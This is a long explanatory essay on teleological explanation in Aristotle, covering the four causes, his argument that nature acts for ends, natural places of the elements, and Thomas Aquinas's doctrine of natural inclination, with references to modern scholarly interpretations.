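# Final causes and natural inclination: how nature was explained by its ends, and what became of such explanations

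## What is it to explain something in nature by its end?

A teleological explanation accounts for a thing or event by citing its end, that for the sake of which it exists or happens. Philosophers who take the end to be a cause in its own right call it a final cause, from the Latin *finis*. The Greek philosopher Aristotle (384–322 BC) gave the doctrine its lasting form, and for about two thousand years many of his successors applied it to stones and teeth as readily as to human choices. In the seventeenth century, physicists largely stopped using it to explain how bodies move. Biologists and philosophers still disagree about how much of it biology needs.

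When someone lets go of a stone, it falls. One way to explain this is by what pushes or pulls the stone. The hand no longer holds it up, and the Earth's gravity draws it down. Another way is by where the stone is going. An Aristotelian would have said that an unsupported heavy body moves toward its natural place at the middle of the cosmos, where such bodies come to rest, and that this place is part of the reason it falls.

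This second answer sounds strange to a modern ear when it is given about a stone, but everyone gives it about people. Aristotle's *Physics* uses the example of people who went to war because there had been a raid, or so that they might rule. Both answers can be true of one war, and neither makes the other redundant. In the *Posterior Analytics*, his treatise on scientific proof, Aristotle gives an example from outside human conduct. Light gets out of a lantern because small particles necessarily pass through larger pores (he assumes for the example that light travels in this way), and also so that we do not stumble. We can therefore name the end without denying the mechanism, and we may still ask about the end after describing the mechanism.

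### Four answers to "why?"

The Greek word *aitia*, which translators render as "cause", has a wider meaning than the English word. Aristotle lists the letters as an *aitia* of the syllable and the ratio 2:1 as an *aitia* of the octave, though nobody would say in English that a ratio causes an octave. Each answers a question beginning with "why", so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* suggests thinking of an Aristotelian cause as a type of explanation. The entry also cautions that the four causes are more than habits of speech, because Aristotle holds that some parts of the world explain others and that a good answer describes this relation.

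A house has causes of all four kinds, and Aristotle's *Metaphysics* comes back to it several times.

- The material cause is what the house comes from and still consists of: earth and stones, or bricks and timbers.
- The formal cause is what it is to be a house, which a good definition states. Aristotle offers "a receptacle to shelter chattels and living beings", or something of the sort.
- The efficient cause is where the change starts: the builder or, more exactly, the art of building.
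- The final cause is what the house is for, the function it fulfils.

The efficient cause comes closest to what "cause" now means. For a house, Aristotle prefers to name the art of building as this cause because he wants the most precise description. A man builds because he is a builder, and a builder builds by virtue of his art. If the same man also plays the flute, then a flute-player caused the house, but only incidentally, because his flute-playing doesn't explain how it was built.

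The form and end of a house are nearly the same, since anyone who says what a house is has more or less said what it is for. Aristotle thinks that form and end often coincide. In living things, he thinks the efficient cause coincides with them too, because the parent that starts the process is of the same kind as the adult that results. As he puts it, "man generates man". The four kinds of answer therefore need not refer to four separate things.

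Not everything has all four causes. The efficient cause of a lunar eclipse is the earth, which blocks the moon's light, but Aristotle says the final cause "perhaps does not exist". He also observes that mathematicians never prove anything by arguing that it is better that way.

Two things can cause each other in different ways. Hard work produces fitness, and fitness is what the hard work is for. In Aristotle's usage, the work is the efficient cause of the fitness, and the fitness is the end of the work. This would be circular only if "cause" meant just "what produces".

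### Matter, form and the half-built house

In this vocabulary, matter is whatever takes on an organisation, and form is the organisation that makes it the kind of thing it is. Form is therefore more than outward shape. Aristotle argues that a house is not bricks plus their juxtaposition, just as a syllable is not letters plus their juxtaposition. If the juxtaposition were one more ingredient, we would still have to explain what joins it to the bricks. The form makes the bricks one thing, a house, rather than a heap.

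Aristotle ties this pair of terms to another, potentiality and actuality. Someone who defines a house as stones, bricks and timbers describes the potential house, while someone who defines it as a shelter describes the actual one. He explains actuality by comparison rather than a strict definition. It stands to potentiality as a person who is building stands to one who can build, or as waking stands to sleeping.

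Something can eventually become a thing without yet being potentially that thing. Earth is not potentially a statue, since it would first have to become bronze. Materials are potentially a house only when nothing in them prevents it and nothing remains for anyone to add, take away or change. But when the source of change lies inside a thing, the thing is potentially whatever it will become of itself if nothing outside hinders it. On this view, the stone lacks nothing it needs in order to fall, even while the hand keeps it from falling.

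Aristotle also connects ends with actuality, since he holds that an ability exists for the sake of its exercise. Animals have sight in order to see, rather than the other way round, and people learn the art of building in order to build.

An end does not always come at the finish of a process. Aristotle distinguishes changes such as building, which stop when they reach their result, from activities such as seeing, whose end is present throughout. A person building a house has not yet built it, but a person seeing something has already seen it.

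### Nature as an inner source of change

"Nature" also has a technical sense in Aristotle's *Physics*, where a thing's nature is a source of change and rest that belongs to the thing itself, in virtue of what it is. Change here includes growth and alteration of quality as well as movement from place to place. Animals and plants have natures in this sense, and so do the simple bodies (earth, water, air and fire), but beds and coats do not. A dropped bed falls because it is made of heavy material, not because it is a bed.

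An inner source of change counts as a thing's nature only if the thing has it by being the kind of thing it is. Aristotle contrasts this with a doctor who cures himself. The source of the cure is inside the patient, but he does not have the art of medicine by being a patient. He merely happens to be both patient and doctor.

If a thing has an inner source of movement, we can divide its movements into those that agree with that source and those that go against it. Aristotle writes that a stone travels upwards and downwards by necessity, "but not by the same necessity". It moves downwards by its own tendency and upwards because something constrains it. The usual names for these are natural and forced motion. Older English books call forced motion "violent", even when it is gentle.

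Much of this vocabulary reached later Europe through the scholastics, the philosophers and theologians who taught in its universities between roughly 1200 and 1650. They worked from Latin translations of Aristotle and of philosophers who had commented on him in Arabic, including Avicenna and Averroes. Their academic writing mainly took the form of commentary on authoritative texts, very often Aristotle's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Causation*. They disagreed with Aristotle and with each other about many details, but almost all of them kept the scheme of matter and form. They held that a thing changes by losing one form and gaining another, and that its form is an active principle, responsible for what it does to other things.

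### Outcome, end and intention

Someone who explains a stone's fall by its destination might mean that falling stones regularly end up on the ground, that they fall for the sake of being there, or that some mind, the stone's or another's, intends them to arrive. Both defenders and critics of final causes have often slid from one of these claims to another. Aristotle's *Physics* already provides the distinctions needed to separate them. He distinguishes things that happen always or for the most part from things that do not, and events that are for the sake of something from events that are not. He then divides the events that are for the sake of something by whether they accord with deliberate intention.

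A regular outcome need not be an end. Every human life finishes in death, and a poet whom Aristotle quotes had said of a man that he has "the end for the sake of which he was born". Aristotle calls this absurd, because not every last stage is an end, "but only that which is best". The English word "end" obscures this distinction because it can also mean a mere stopping place. For Aristotle, a final cause is a good of some kind, though he adds that an apparent good is enough. The claim that stones fall for the sake of reaching the ground is therefore much stronger than the claim that they always reach it.

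A useful result is not necessarily an end either. In one of Aristotle's examples, a tripod falls and lands on its feet, where it can serve as a seat, but it did not fall for the sake of that. A horse wanders back and is saved by coming, but it did not come for the sake of safety. Aristotle also describes a falling stone that hits a man. It did not fall in order to hit him, although it might have if somebody had thrown it.

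Aristotle says that both nature and thought produce events that are for the sake of something, so his use of the phrase does not imply that anyone has the end in mind. His standard comparison is with craft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a reading of this comparison that does not depend on the craftsman's psychology, although craft may seem to require a mind. To cast a bronze statue, a sculptor makes a model, prepares a mould, melts the bronze and pours it. Each step makes sense only in view of the statue to come, yet the art of casting explains why these steps are needed, and in what order, without reference to what a particular sculptor believes or wants. The entry acknowledges that some critics still find the model too psychological for nature, since they think it needs an agent who is somehow sensitive to the end.

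An action can also fail to produce its intended result. If a man takes a walk to move his bowels and the walk has no effect, Aristotle says that he has walked "in vain". Nobody could sensibly complain of having bathed in vain because the sun was not eclipsed, since bathing was never a means to an eclipse. The contrast shows what an end adds to a regularity. When most things of a certain sort finish in one state, one that does not is an exception, and it has also failed if it was for the sake of that state.

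A person can act for a purpose and get a result that suits him, even though that result was not his purpose. Aristotle gives the example of a man collecting subscriptions for a feast who goes somewhere on other business and happens to get some of the money there. He would have gone to collect the money had he known, but he went for another reason, so collecting it does not explain why he went.

Observing a stone fall many times establishes that the outcome is regular. Claiming that it falls for an end requires a further reason, and claiming that a mind directs it requires yet another.

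### Ends that belong to a thing and ends that others give it

A lantern is for lighting the way only because people make and use lanterns for that purpose. Its end is imposed, which means that a designer, a user or a director has given it that end. An intrinsic end belongs to a thing because of what the thing itself is. Aristotle did not use these two labels, but they rest on his distinction between products of art and things that exist by nature.

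Aristotle reports an illustration from Antiphon, a Greek thinker of the previous century. If a wooden bed were planted and the rotting wood could still put up a shoot, what came up would be wood and not a bed. Antiphon concluded that the wood is the bed's real nature and its arrangement merely incidental. Aristotle replies that a human being does come from a human being, so the form of a living thing has at least as good a claim to be its nature as the material has. The two agree that the bed's arrangement is incidental to the wood, which did not grow in order to be slept on.

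People can impose an end on a thing by using it as well as by making it. Aristotle remarks that we treat everything as if it were there for our sake. In his example of a ship's helm, the helmsman, who will use it, prescribes its form, and the maker knows which wood will serve. An imposed end requires a mind somewhere, but the mind need not be in the thing that has the end, as with the helm, which intends nothing.

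An object can have an imposed end and a natural end at the same time. An ox pulls a plough for the farmer's purposes, but on Aristotle's account its teeth grow for the sake of the ox. A stone that props a door open has an imposed end for as long as somebody wants the door open. If the stone also falls for an end, as the Aristotelians held, it has that end because it is heavy, whether or not anyone has a use for the stone.

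## Why did Aristotle think that nature acts for ends?

In the *Physics* (book II, chapter 8), Aristotle asks whether particular things with an inner source of change, such as an ox or an olive tree, develop as they do for the sake of anything. He does not use "nature" here to mean a single power that runs the world. He begins by stating the case of philosophers who would deny that an ox's teeth grow for the sake of the ox, and then he answers them.

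### Rain, corn and teeth

Aristotle's opponents start with the example of rain. In his version of their argument, what rises must cool, what has cooled must become water, and the water must come down. The corn then grows, but the rain did not fall to make it grow. Rain also spoils corn on the threshing floor, and nobody thinks it fell to do that. Olesiak (2015), in *Necessity and the Physicalist Account in Aristotle's Physics*, adds a step that the opponents seem to rely on, namely that if rain fell for the sake of the crop, it would never ruin one.

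They then ask why teeth should be any different. Front teeth come up sharp and can tear food, while molars come up broad and can grind it. Perhaps the materials make them come up this way, and their usefulness is a coincidence. To explain why nearly all the animals we see are so well equipped, the opponents say that animals survived if their parts happened to come together as if for an end. The others perished and still do, like the "man-faced ox-progeny" described by Empedocles, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC.

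The monsters come from Empedocles, but Aristotle may have constructed part of the argument himself. Scharle (2015), in *Man from man but not bed from bed*, calls the opponent "Empedoclean" because Empedocles did not pose this problem and might not have endorsed it. Giardina (2016), in *Empedocles and the Other Physiologists in Aristotle's Physics II 8*, sees a closer match between the argument and Empedocles, who appealed to chance to explain both the distribution of the elements in the cosmos and the parts of animals. These correspond to the rain and the teeth.

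Empedocles held that separate body parts, such as heads without necks, first arose from the earth and later joined into monsters and animals. According to Olesiak, he also thought that in every pregnancy tiny parts from all over the parents' bodies combine at random, and that only some of the combinations survive.

On this view, the same teeth can be explained by both necessity and coincidence, because each material does what it must, but nothing requires these materials to meet. Giardina reports an everyday example from Philoponus, a commentator of the sixth century AD. We say that weeds came up by chance among our plants, although we know that they had a material cause.

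### The argument from regularity

Aristotle's main reply takes only a few lines. With its steps numbered and slightly rearranged, it runs:

1. Teeth, like other natural things, come about in the same way always or for the most part.
2. Nothing that comes about by coincidence does so always or for the most part.
3. So teeth do not come about by coincidence.
4. Such things come about either by coincidence or for an end.
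5. So teeth come about for an end.
6. Teeth come about by nature, as even the opponents would agree.
7. So some things that come about by nature come about for an end.

Aristotle supports the claim about coincidence with an example from the weather. Nobody calls frequent rain in winter a coincidence, but we would call it one in the dog-days, the hottest part of summer.

The reasoning is valid, so the opponents have to reject one of its assumptions. Scharle shows how they could respond to the claim that teeth come about regularly. If the claim is about all of time, they will deny it, because they think today's species are the survivors of a disorderly past. If it is only about the present, they can accept it and deny that coincidences are always rare, since an arrangement that began by chance may have become common by surviving. Aristotle believed that species have always existed. Some scholars,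 including John Cooper, think his argument depends on this belief. If they are right, the argument gives the opponents no reason to change their minds.

Olesiak defends Aristotle by separating the origin of a species from the birth of its members. A lucky combination of materials might explain how the first dog came to have sharp front teeth, given enough time. It is a poor explanation of why puppies keep growing the same teeth as their parents, because lucky combinations are too rare to account for something that happens so often. This is a good objection to Empedocles if he really thought that every embryo forms at random. It doesn't work against someone who thinks that a kind arose by chance and that its members have inherited their arrangement ever since.

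### Regular necessity without an end

The claim that such things are either coincidental or for an end is harder to defend. Something might happen every time simply because the materials make it happen, and Aristotle accepts such cases. Lunar eclipses recur, and he doubts that they have a final cause. Scharle cites Aristotle's account of bile as an unavoidable by-product of the liver. On that account, bile is neither coincidental nor for an end, and a healthier liver produces less of it.

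So Aristotle cannot mean that everything is either coincidental or for an end. Scharle takes him to mean only the cases under discussion, which look purposive to both sides. Aristotle's opponents themselves mention parts "in which we suppose that there is purpose", so they have accepted the burden of explaining this appearance away. They offer coincidence as the explanation, and if it fails, the appearance of purpose stands.

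This may be enough against the opponents in the text, but a different opponent could argue without appealing to coincidence. Suppose the materials in a puppy's jaw produce sharp front teeth every time, by necessity. Puppies will then regularly have teeth that are useful for tearing food, even though their usefulness played no part in producing them.

Aristotle's defenders can answer that this leaves the most important fact unexplained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, the opponents have to explain both why teeth grow regularly and why their growth is regularly connected with what the animal needs. If the growth is necessary and the benefit a coincidence, there is no reason why the two should keep occurring together. The entry presents this as an inference to the best explanation, not as a proof that there are final causes. The strength of such an inference depends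 on what alternatives are available, and Aristotle did not have to compare his explanation with natural selection.

Aristotle also thought that materials can do little by themselves. In his physics the elements have simple movements, such as earth's movement downward and fire's upward. Olesiak remarks that nothing in the nature of earth makes it form teeth. If that is right, the puppy's materials could never regularly produce its teeth on their own, which rules out the supposed alternative. But the argument then depends heavily on a theory of matter, and anyone who thinks that matter can do more can resist its conclusion.

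### Does the rain have an end?

Aristotle's remark about winter rain has caused a long dispute. If frequent winter rain is not a coincidence, and if it must be either a coincidence or for an end, then it falls for an end. But his opponents had used rain as their plainest example of something that has no end.

One response is to confine ends to living things and treat the winter rain only as an example of regularity. Olesiak argues mainly that rain is a poor model for organisms. An acorn has a single inner source of change, which starts its growth, directs it and stops it at maturity. Rain has no such source. Heat raises the vapour, cold condenses it, and a shower does only what its water does. Since rain has no nature of its own, we cannot learn from it whether things that have one develop for ends.

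David Furley and David Sedley take Aristotle to mean that winter rain falls for the sake of the crops. Sedley goes further and finds in Aristotle an order in which lower things exist for higher ones, and ultimately for human beings. Some remarks in the *Politics* seem to support him, although most scholars doubt that Aristotle held such a view. Such an order would not require a creator, since Aristotle thought that species had no beginning.

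Scharle objects that on this reading Aristotle argues badly. His opponents had offered the growth of the corn as an obvious coincidence. They had also said that rain comes from cooling, so they hardly needed to be told that it comes in winter. It is unclear why that should persuade them that it falls for the sake of the corn.

She herself proposes that water has an end of its own, whether or not anything grows. She draws on Aristotle's other works, where water rises as vapour when the sun approaches and falls back to its natural place when the sun recedes. Each movement prepares for the other, so together they form a cycle. This cycle is the closest water can come to the everlasting circular motion of the heavens. Animals come close to that motion by reproducing. Summer rain has a different cause, a "recoil" of hot and cold, and is not part of the cycle.

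On this reading, Aristotle charges his opponents with inconsistency. They do not call winter rain a coincidence, so they should not call the generation of animals one, because it is at least as regular. Scharle finds the same pattern earlier in the *Physics*, where Aristotle criticizes Democritus for attributing the heavens to chance but not plants and animals, although the heavens move more regularly.

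Mariska Leunissen has objected that the sun's retreat causes the rain but does not happen for the sake of rain. Scharle replies that Aristotle concludes only that nature is for an end, which does not require every efficient cause to act for one. A further difficulty is that Aristotle's opponents may agree that winter rain is no coincidence because they think it falls by necessity. They could then say the same of animals and still recognise no end in either.

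Other readings give rain less of a purpose. Giardina thinks that, for Aristotle, a particular shower has no end, although the seasonal circulation of water belongs to a purposeful cosmic order. *Elemental Teleology and an Interpretation of the Rainfall Example in Physics 2.8* argues that the elements move only to reach their proper places, so rain does not fall for the sake of the crops. Aristotle never says in II.8 what winter rain is for, so his interpreters have to look to his other works for an answer.

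### Building, growing and going wrong

Besides the argument from regularity, Aristotle argues from a comparison with craft. A builder lays the foundations before the roof for the sake of the finished house. Aristotle claims that if houses grew naturally, they would form in the same steps, and that if people could make natural things by craft, they would follow nature's steps. Earlier stages are related to later ones in the same way in building and in growth. So if the earlier stages of building are for the sake of the later ones, the earlier stages of growth must be too.

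He then turns to cases where deliberation seems less and less likely. He notes that people wonder whether spiders and ants work by intelligence. Swallows, he says, build nests without inquiry or deliberation, and plants grow leaves to shade their fruit and send their roots down for nourishment.

The comparison will persuade someone who thinks building is purposive because its steps are ordered, but someone who thinks the builder's plan makes it purposive can accept that a seed grows in the same order and still deny that its growth has an end. Rivers also reach the sea through a fixed series of stages. Aristotle would answer that an end must be good as well as last, but then order alone does not show that a process has an end. The roots and the spider's web are better evidence because in those cases the steps also benefit the plant or the animal.

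Aristotle explains monstrous births as failures to reach an end, caused by some corruption in the seed. Such births seem to support his opponents, since they suggest that nature produces good and bad arrangements indifferently. Aristotle compares them to mistakes in the arts. A grammarian who writes something incorrectly and a doctor who pours out the wrong dose were each trying to do something. The comparison shows that someone who believes in ends can make sense of monsters, but it doesn't establish that there are ends, because only someone who already believes in them will describe a deformed calf as a failure.

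The reference to seed is also aimed at Empedocles. Aristotle quotes his phrase about something "whole-natured" that came first, and says that it must have meant seed. But each kind of seed tends towards the same result unless something interferes, and if anything could come from any seed, there would be no such thing as nature. Aristotle also asks whether there were once vines with the heads of olives to match the oxen with the faces of men. He thinks the idea absurd but says that his opponents are committed to it.

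### Ships, doctors and deliberation

Aristotle holds that a root can act for an end without thinking about water, since he finds it absurd to deny a purpose merely because we don't see anyone deliberating. "Art does not deliberate", he says. A practised writer, for instance, doesn't stop to consider how to form each letter. Aristotle adds that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, it would produce the same results by nature. In this image, which Thomas Aquinas later adapted, the ship would come about by the same steps, but their source would be inside the wood.

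Aristotle's even better illustration is a doctor who treats himself. He had used this example earlier to show what a nature is not, but here he is more interested in how the doctor resembles nature. The source of the cure and the body it changes belong to the same man, much as the source of an oak's growth is in the oak.

These images answer the objection that every end needs a mind thinking about it at the time. They are less effective against a critic who says that shipbuilding gets its end from the people who practise it, because people developed it to get the ships they wanted. On this view, an art inside the wood would still need an explanation of how it came to have an end.

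### The saw

In the next chapter, II.9, Aristotle explains what part the materials play. He compares his opponents to someone who thinks a wall comes about because heavy things naturally go down and light things up, so that the stones end up at the bottom, the earth above them and the wood on top. He agrees that there would be no wall without these materials, but says that it comes about in order to shelter and guard things.

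He makes the same point about a saw. Sawing is a certain kind of dividing that requires teeth of a certain kind, and such teeth have to be made of iron. So if a saw is to do its job, it must be made of iron. Scholars call this hypothetical necessity, because the iron is necessary on the hypothesis that the end is to be achieved.

Something is necessary in the simple sense when it follows from what is already there. In Olesiak's example, a statue is necessarily firm because it is made of marble. Hypothetical necessity belongs to whatever an end requires. If there is to be a saw, there must be iron, but the presence of iron doesn't make it necessary that there will ever be a saw.

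Aristotle compares this with geometry. The angles of a triangle add up to two right angles because of what a straight line is. If they did not, a straight line would not be what it is. In making a saw, the end corresponds to the premise, because we reason from it even though it comes last in time, and the iron corresponds to the conclusion. Without iron there will be no saw, just as a premise cannot be true if its conclusion is false.

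The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against treating hypothetical necessity as a mere list of conditions, since we can know the conditions for a thing without having explained it. It gives an example from Aristotle's *Parts of Animals*. Empedocles had said that the human spine is divided into vertebrae because the fetus twists in the womb. Aristotle replies that the fetus must already have the power to twist this way, which Empedocles leaves unexplained. Empedocles also forgets that the fetus comes from a fully developed human being. To understand why vertebrae exist and form as they do, we have to consider what a spine does in an adult's life.

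### Could the materials be enough?

Aristotle says in II.9 that a product is not due to its materials "except as its material". He might mean that the materials could never produce a spine or a tooth by themselves, or that even if they could, we would not understand the result without knowing what it was for.

Allan Gotthelf defended a version of the stronger claim in an influential 1976 paper. As Olesiak summarises it, something develops for the sake of an end if it has a potential for that end that cannot be reduced to the potentials of its elements. An acorn, on this account, has a potential to become an oak beyond anything its earth and water can do. This reading fits Aristotle's low opinion of the elements and explains why he would not accept regular material necessity as a rival explanation of teeth. It also makes his position depend on a claim about matter that chemistry might refute.

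Susan Sauvé Meyer instead thinks the opponents deny that an animal has a nature of its own, so they are not trying to reduce that nature to the animal's materials. If she is right, Aristotle can defeat them by showing that animals do have such natures. Whether the materials could account for those natures would be a separate question.

Scholars also differ over what sort of cause an end is. David Charles distinguishes two forms of teleology in the *Physics*: agency, where an agent desires and chooses the goal, and functionality. Teeth would belong under functionality, so no agent has to want them. Leunissen separates the end itself from whoever benefits by it, and gives only the end a causal role. Monte Johnson argues against reading providential design into Aristotle, who says that art imitates nature and not the reverse. Olesiak thinks that the efficient cause does the acting and that the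 final cause, which strictly speaking does not act, is the point at which that activity properly stops.

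## What was a natural inclination, and how did it explain a falling stone?

Aristotle's best evidence for ends in nature comes from living things, whose parts are useful to them. A stone is a harder case, because it has no useful parts and doesn't grow. Thirteenth-century readers of Aristotle nevertheless explained its fall in the same way as the growth of a tooth. They said that a stone has a natural inclination toward the middle of the cosmos, meaning a tendency that follows from its form. They did not think the stone was aware of anything.

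### The four elements and their places

In Aristotle's physics, a stone consists mostly of earth, one of the four elements, or simple bodies. Book IV of *On the Heavens* ranks the elements by weight. Aristotle calls earth absolutely heavy because it sinks below all the others, and fire absolutely light because it rises above them. Water and air both rise above earth and sink in fire, and water sinks in air. If nothing disturbed the elements, they would lie in layers, with earth around the centre of the universe, then water, air and fire. Each element's layer is its natural place.

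On this view, not every body has weight. Aristotle argues that fire has none, because if it had any, it would sink in some other body, and we have no evidence of one. Most things are mixtures and behave according to their predominant element. Aristotle says that a talent of wood is heavier in air than a mina of lead (a sixtieth of a talent), but lighter in water. He explains this by the air in the wood, since air has weight in air but not in water.

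Aristotle infers that heavy things all fall toward a single centre, because their paths make equal angles with the ground on every side. He leaves aside whether this is the centre of the earth or of the cosmos, since the two coincide. Elsewhere in book IV, however, he considers what would happen if they did not. If someone moved the earth to where the moon is, loose pieces of earth would not travel toward it but to the place where the earth is now. A stone's goal is therefore a location, whether or not a mass of earth is already there.

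Aristotle describes a body's movement to its own place as "motion towards its own form", so the place need not pull the stone. Air that has just formed out of water rises at once, and is fully air only when it is up there. He says that asking why earth moves downward is like asking why a curable patient who is being cured becomes healthy and not white. The patient had the potential for health, just as a heavy body has the potential for a low position. Aristotle thinks there is no further mechanism to find, because heaviness is simply a tendency downward.

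### From the hand to the ground

For a reader in the 1260s, the explanation of the stone's fall starts with the earlier process that gave its matter the form of earth, and heaviness with it. A person holding the stone feels that heaviness as pressure on the palm, and when the hand opens, the stone moves straight down.

The Dominican theologian Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) thought that a stone's rest at the end of its fall needs no separate explanation. In *Question Twenty-Two* of his disputed questions *On Truth*, he writes that earth moves downward and rests there by the same nature. Aristotle held that each part of the earth has the same natural goal as the whole, which is the centre. A stone lying in a field has not reached the centre because other earth is in the way, but it is as close as the rest of the earth allows.

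### What moves the stone?

This explanation does not yet include a mover. Aristotle needs one because in book VIII of the *Physics* he is working toward a first mover that is not moved by anything else, and his argument depends on the principle that everything in motion is moved by something. When a stone flies upward, we can usually see who threw it. When an animal walks, we know that it moves itself, and the only difficulty is to distinguish what does the moving from what is moved. In chapter 4, Aristotle says that the hardest cases are things like the falling stone, which move naturally but are not alive.

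Aristotle defines a thing's nature as an inner source of change, but he denies that a falling stone moves itself. He argues that only living things move themselves. An animal that can make itself walk can also make itself stop, so if fire raised itself, it should be able to lower itself too. A self-mover also needs one part that acts and another that is acted on, and a continuous lump of earth has no such division.

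Aristotle's own answer relies on two senses of "potentially". A student who is learning geometry potentially knows it, but needs a teacher to come to know it. A trained geometer who is thinking about something else potentially knows it in a different sense, because he can start thinking about triangles at any moment unless something interferes. Aristotle applies this distinction to light and heavy bodies. Water is potentially light in the first sense, because it can turn into air. Air held down under water is already light, and it will rise as soon as whatever is holding it down is removed.

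A heavy body therefore has two movers. One is whatever generated it and so made it heavy, much as the teacher made the student a geometer. The other is whatever removes the obstacle, though Aristotle says this moves the body only incidentally. His examples are someone pulling a pillar from under a roof or taking a stone off a wineskin in water. For the stone in the hand, the movers are the process that formed it, perhaps thousands of years ago, and the person who lets go. The stone has an inner source of undergoing motion, but not of causing it.

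This preserves Aristotle's principle, but neither mover acts on the stone while it is falling. The person has already let go, and whatever generated the stone may no longer exist. Pfeiffer (2023), in *Comments on Hayes*, summarises Hayes's proposal that an element's inclination (*rhopē* in Greek) is both its nature and its mover. On this reading, inclination is active when the element keeps itself at rest in its proper place, and passive when another element moves it there. The stone would then have a mover throughout its fall. But the text seems to count against Hayes, because Aristotle ends the chapter by naming only the generator and the remover of the obstacle as movers, and he has just denied that the stone has an inner source of causing motion.

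Aquinas follows Aristotle and connects the fall to the generator more explicitly. In *Of The Passions Of The Soul In Particular*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he says that the generator gives a body both its weight and the movement that results from weight. On this account, the generator need not be present during the fall, because it gave the stone the form from which the fall follows.

### An inclination for every form

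Aquinas extended this pattern to everything in nature. In the article *Whether the appetite is a special power of the soul?*, he writes that "some inclination follows every form". The form of fire, for example, inclines it to rise and to generate more fire. Matchulat (2021) points out in *Thomas Aquinas on Natural Inclinations* that Aquinas uses the Latin words for "inclination" and "appetite" interchangeably, and that neither refers to a feeling. Matchulat recommends "directedness" as a translation because "desire" suggests consciousness.

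Aquinas distinguishes three levels of appetite. Natural appetite follows from the form that a thing has by nature, and even stones have it. Animals can also take in the forms of other things by perceiving them. A dog that smells meat takes in the smell without becoming meat, and its inclination toward what it perceives is called sensory appetite. Human beings can also judge with the intellect that something is good, and the will is the inclination that follows this judgement. The will responds freely, unlike sensory appetite in animals, which responds by necessity. Aquinas adds that natural appetite also depends on knowledge, but that this knowledge is God's and not the stone's.

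A thing with a higher appetite still has the lower ones, so a dog falls off a wall just as a stone does. The dog's individual powers also have natural inclinations, as sight does toward seeing, whereas its sensory appetite is for what suits the whole animal. Matchulat explains that for Aquinas a natural inclination always aims at something really good for the thing, while an appetite that follows awareness may aim at something that only seems good. Matchulat's example is a dog that smells chocolate and wants to eat it, although chocolate is bad for dogs. A stone's natural inclination cannot be misdirected in this way, though something can stop the stone from falling.

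Aquinas even writes of a heavy body's "natural love" for the centre. He means only that the body and the centre suit each other because of the body's weight. He compares weight, which leads to movement, with love, which leads to desire and then to joy when we get what we want. But he says that pleasure strictly requires knowledge of the good that gives it, so a stone takes no pleasure in reaching the ground.

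### Why a power is not enough

Aquinas thinks a stone has an inclination to fall as well as the power to fall. Frost (2022), in *Natural Inclination and Final Causality*, explains that a power accounts only for how an agent is able to act, not for why a natural agent acts whenever it can. A woman on a bench has the power to walk but may sit there all afternoon, while fire burns any dry straw that touches it. Both have powers, so something else must explain the difference. Aquinas thinks that fire has an inclination that determines it to act.

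The scholastics expressed this by saying that nature is "determined to one", while the will is open to opposites. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas cites this contrast in an objection to his own view that the will wants some things by nature. "Determined to one" seems to mean that only one outcome is possible once the form and the circumstances are fixed. It cannot mean that each thing has only one effect, because fire both rises and burns. The will also has a natural inclination toward the good, but this leaves open which particular good a person will choose.

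Aquinas also considers an objection based on this phrase. All things are supposed to seek peace and beauty as well as the good, so they do not seem to be determined to one thing. He replies that these are not separate goals. Peace, for instance, is the removal of whatever stands in the way of a good, and anything that tends toward the good thereby tends toward removing obstacles to it.

A critic could object that an inclination to fall is only a new name for the fact that stones fall. The objection has some force because, as Matchulat says, we first observe what a thing does and then infer its powers and inclinations. Aquinas could answer that an inclination follows from a form, and that a form explains more than one thing. The form of fire explains both why it rises and why it burns, and the form of earth explains both why a stone falls when released and why it stays put afterwards. The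 strength of this answer depends on whether we can say anything about the form beyond what it is supposed to explain.

### What good is the centre to a stone?

Aristotle had said that an end must be a good of some kind, and Aquinas agreed. In the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas says that an agent's end is whatever its inclination tends toward, whether or not the agent knows about it. He then argues that every such end is good. An agent tends toward something definite, which it would not do unless that thing suited it, and what suits a thing is good for it.

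The weak point is the claim that a thing tends only toward what suits it. This is easy to accept if "suits" just means "agrees with its form", but then calling the lower place "good" for the stone means little more than that the stone's form directs it there. If "suits" means "benefits", as food benefits a dog, the claim needs an argument, because it is hard to see how a stone benefits from being lower down.

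Oderberg (2014), in *Being and Goodness*, defends a modern version of the less demanding sense. He defines "good" in its non-moral sense as the fulfilment of appetite, by which he means the natural tendencies of any object, living or not. On that definition, a stone at rest in its natural place has attained a good. A critic may reply that the stone's end is then good only by definition.

Baldner (2018), in *Thomas Aquinas and Natural Inclination in Non-Living Nature*, explains that Aquinas took a thing's natural inclination to be toward what is good both for it and for the universe as a whole, and that his main example was the four elements. If there are natural places, a piece of earth is complete only in its own place, and the order of the cosmos depends on each element tending to its own region.

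Baldner argues that this makes good sense in Aquinas's cosmology but not in ours. He thinks natural substances still have ends, though in a more restricted way than Aquinas believed. The elements are a problem because earth has no natural place in modern physics, and a rock in orbit is no less a rock than one in a field.

According to Baldner, Aquinas relied on the elements to understand human inclinations as directed toward human goods, and to see an intelligent order in the whole world. If falling does a stone no good, we can't use the stone to show that people naturally incline toward what is good for them.

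Someone who wants to keep the claim about people could start from living things instead. Matchulat compares Aquinas with the philosopher Philippa Foot, who held that natural goodness belongs only to living things and to their parts, characteristics and operations. Her view avoids the problem of the stone, but it gives up a single explanation for stones, teeth and choices. Matchulat's own exposition of Aquinas, by contrast, attributes natural directedness even to an electron. Electrons behave in regular ways, but it is no easier to say what is good for an electron than for a stone.

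### Predictions and missing measurements

The theory of natural places had consequences that people could check, at least in principle. Heavy bodies should fall at right angles to the ground everywhere on earth, and they very nearly do. Air should have weight even when surrounded by air, and Aristotle supports this by reporting that an inflated bladder weighs more than an empty one. That is true if the bladder is tightly inflated, because the air inside is compressed. Aristotle also says that a larger quantity of earth moves in the same way as a smaller one, but faster. For ordinary stones over a short drop, any such difference is too small to notice. Nobody could test his claim about moving the earth to where the moon is, although it clearly distinguishes his theory from any in which pieces of earth attract one another.

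People could see that falling stones speed up. In *On Truth*, Aquinas explains this by saying that a natural motion intensifies near its end, because the thing is becoming more like what it tends toward and its inclination grows stronger. Strangely, this implies that a stone falling down a shaft to the centre of the earth would be moving fastest just as it arrived and would then stop, since its nature is to rest there.

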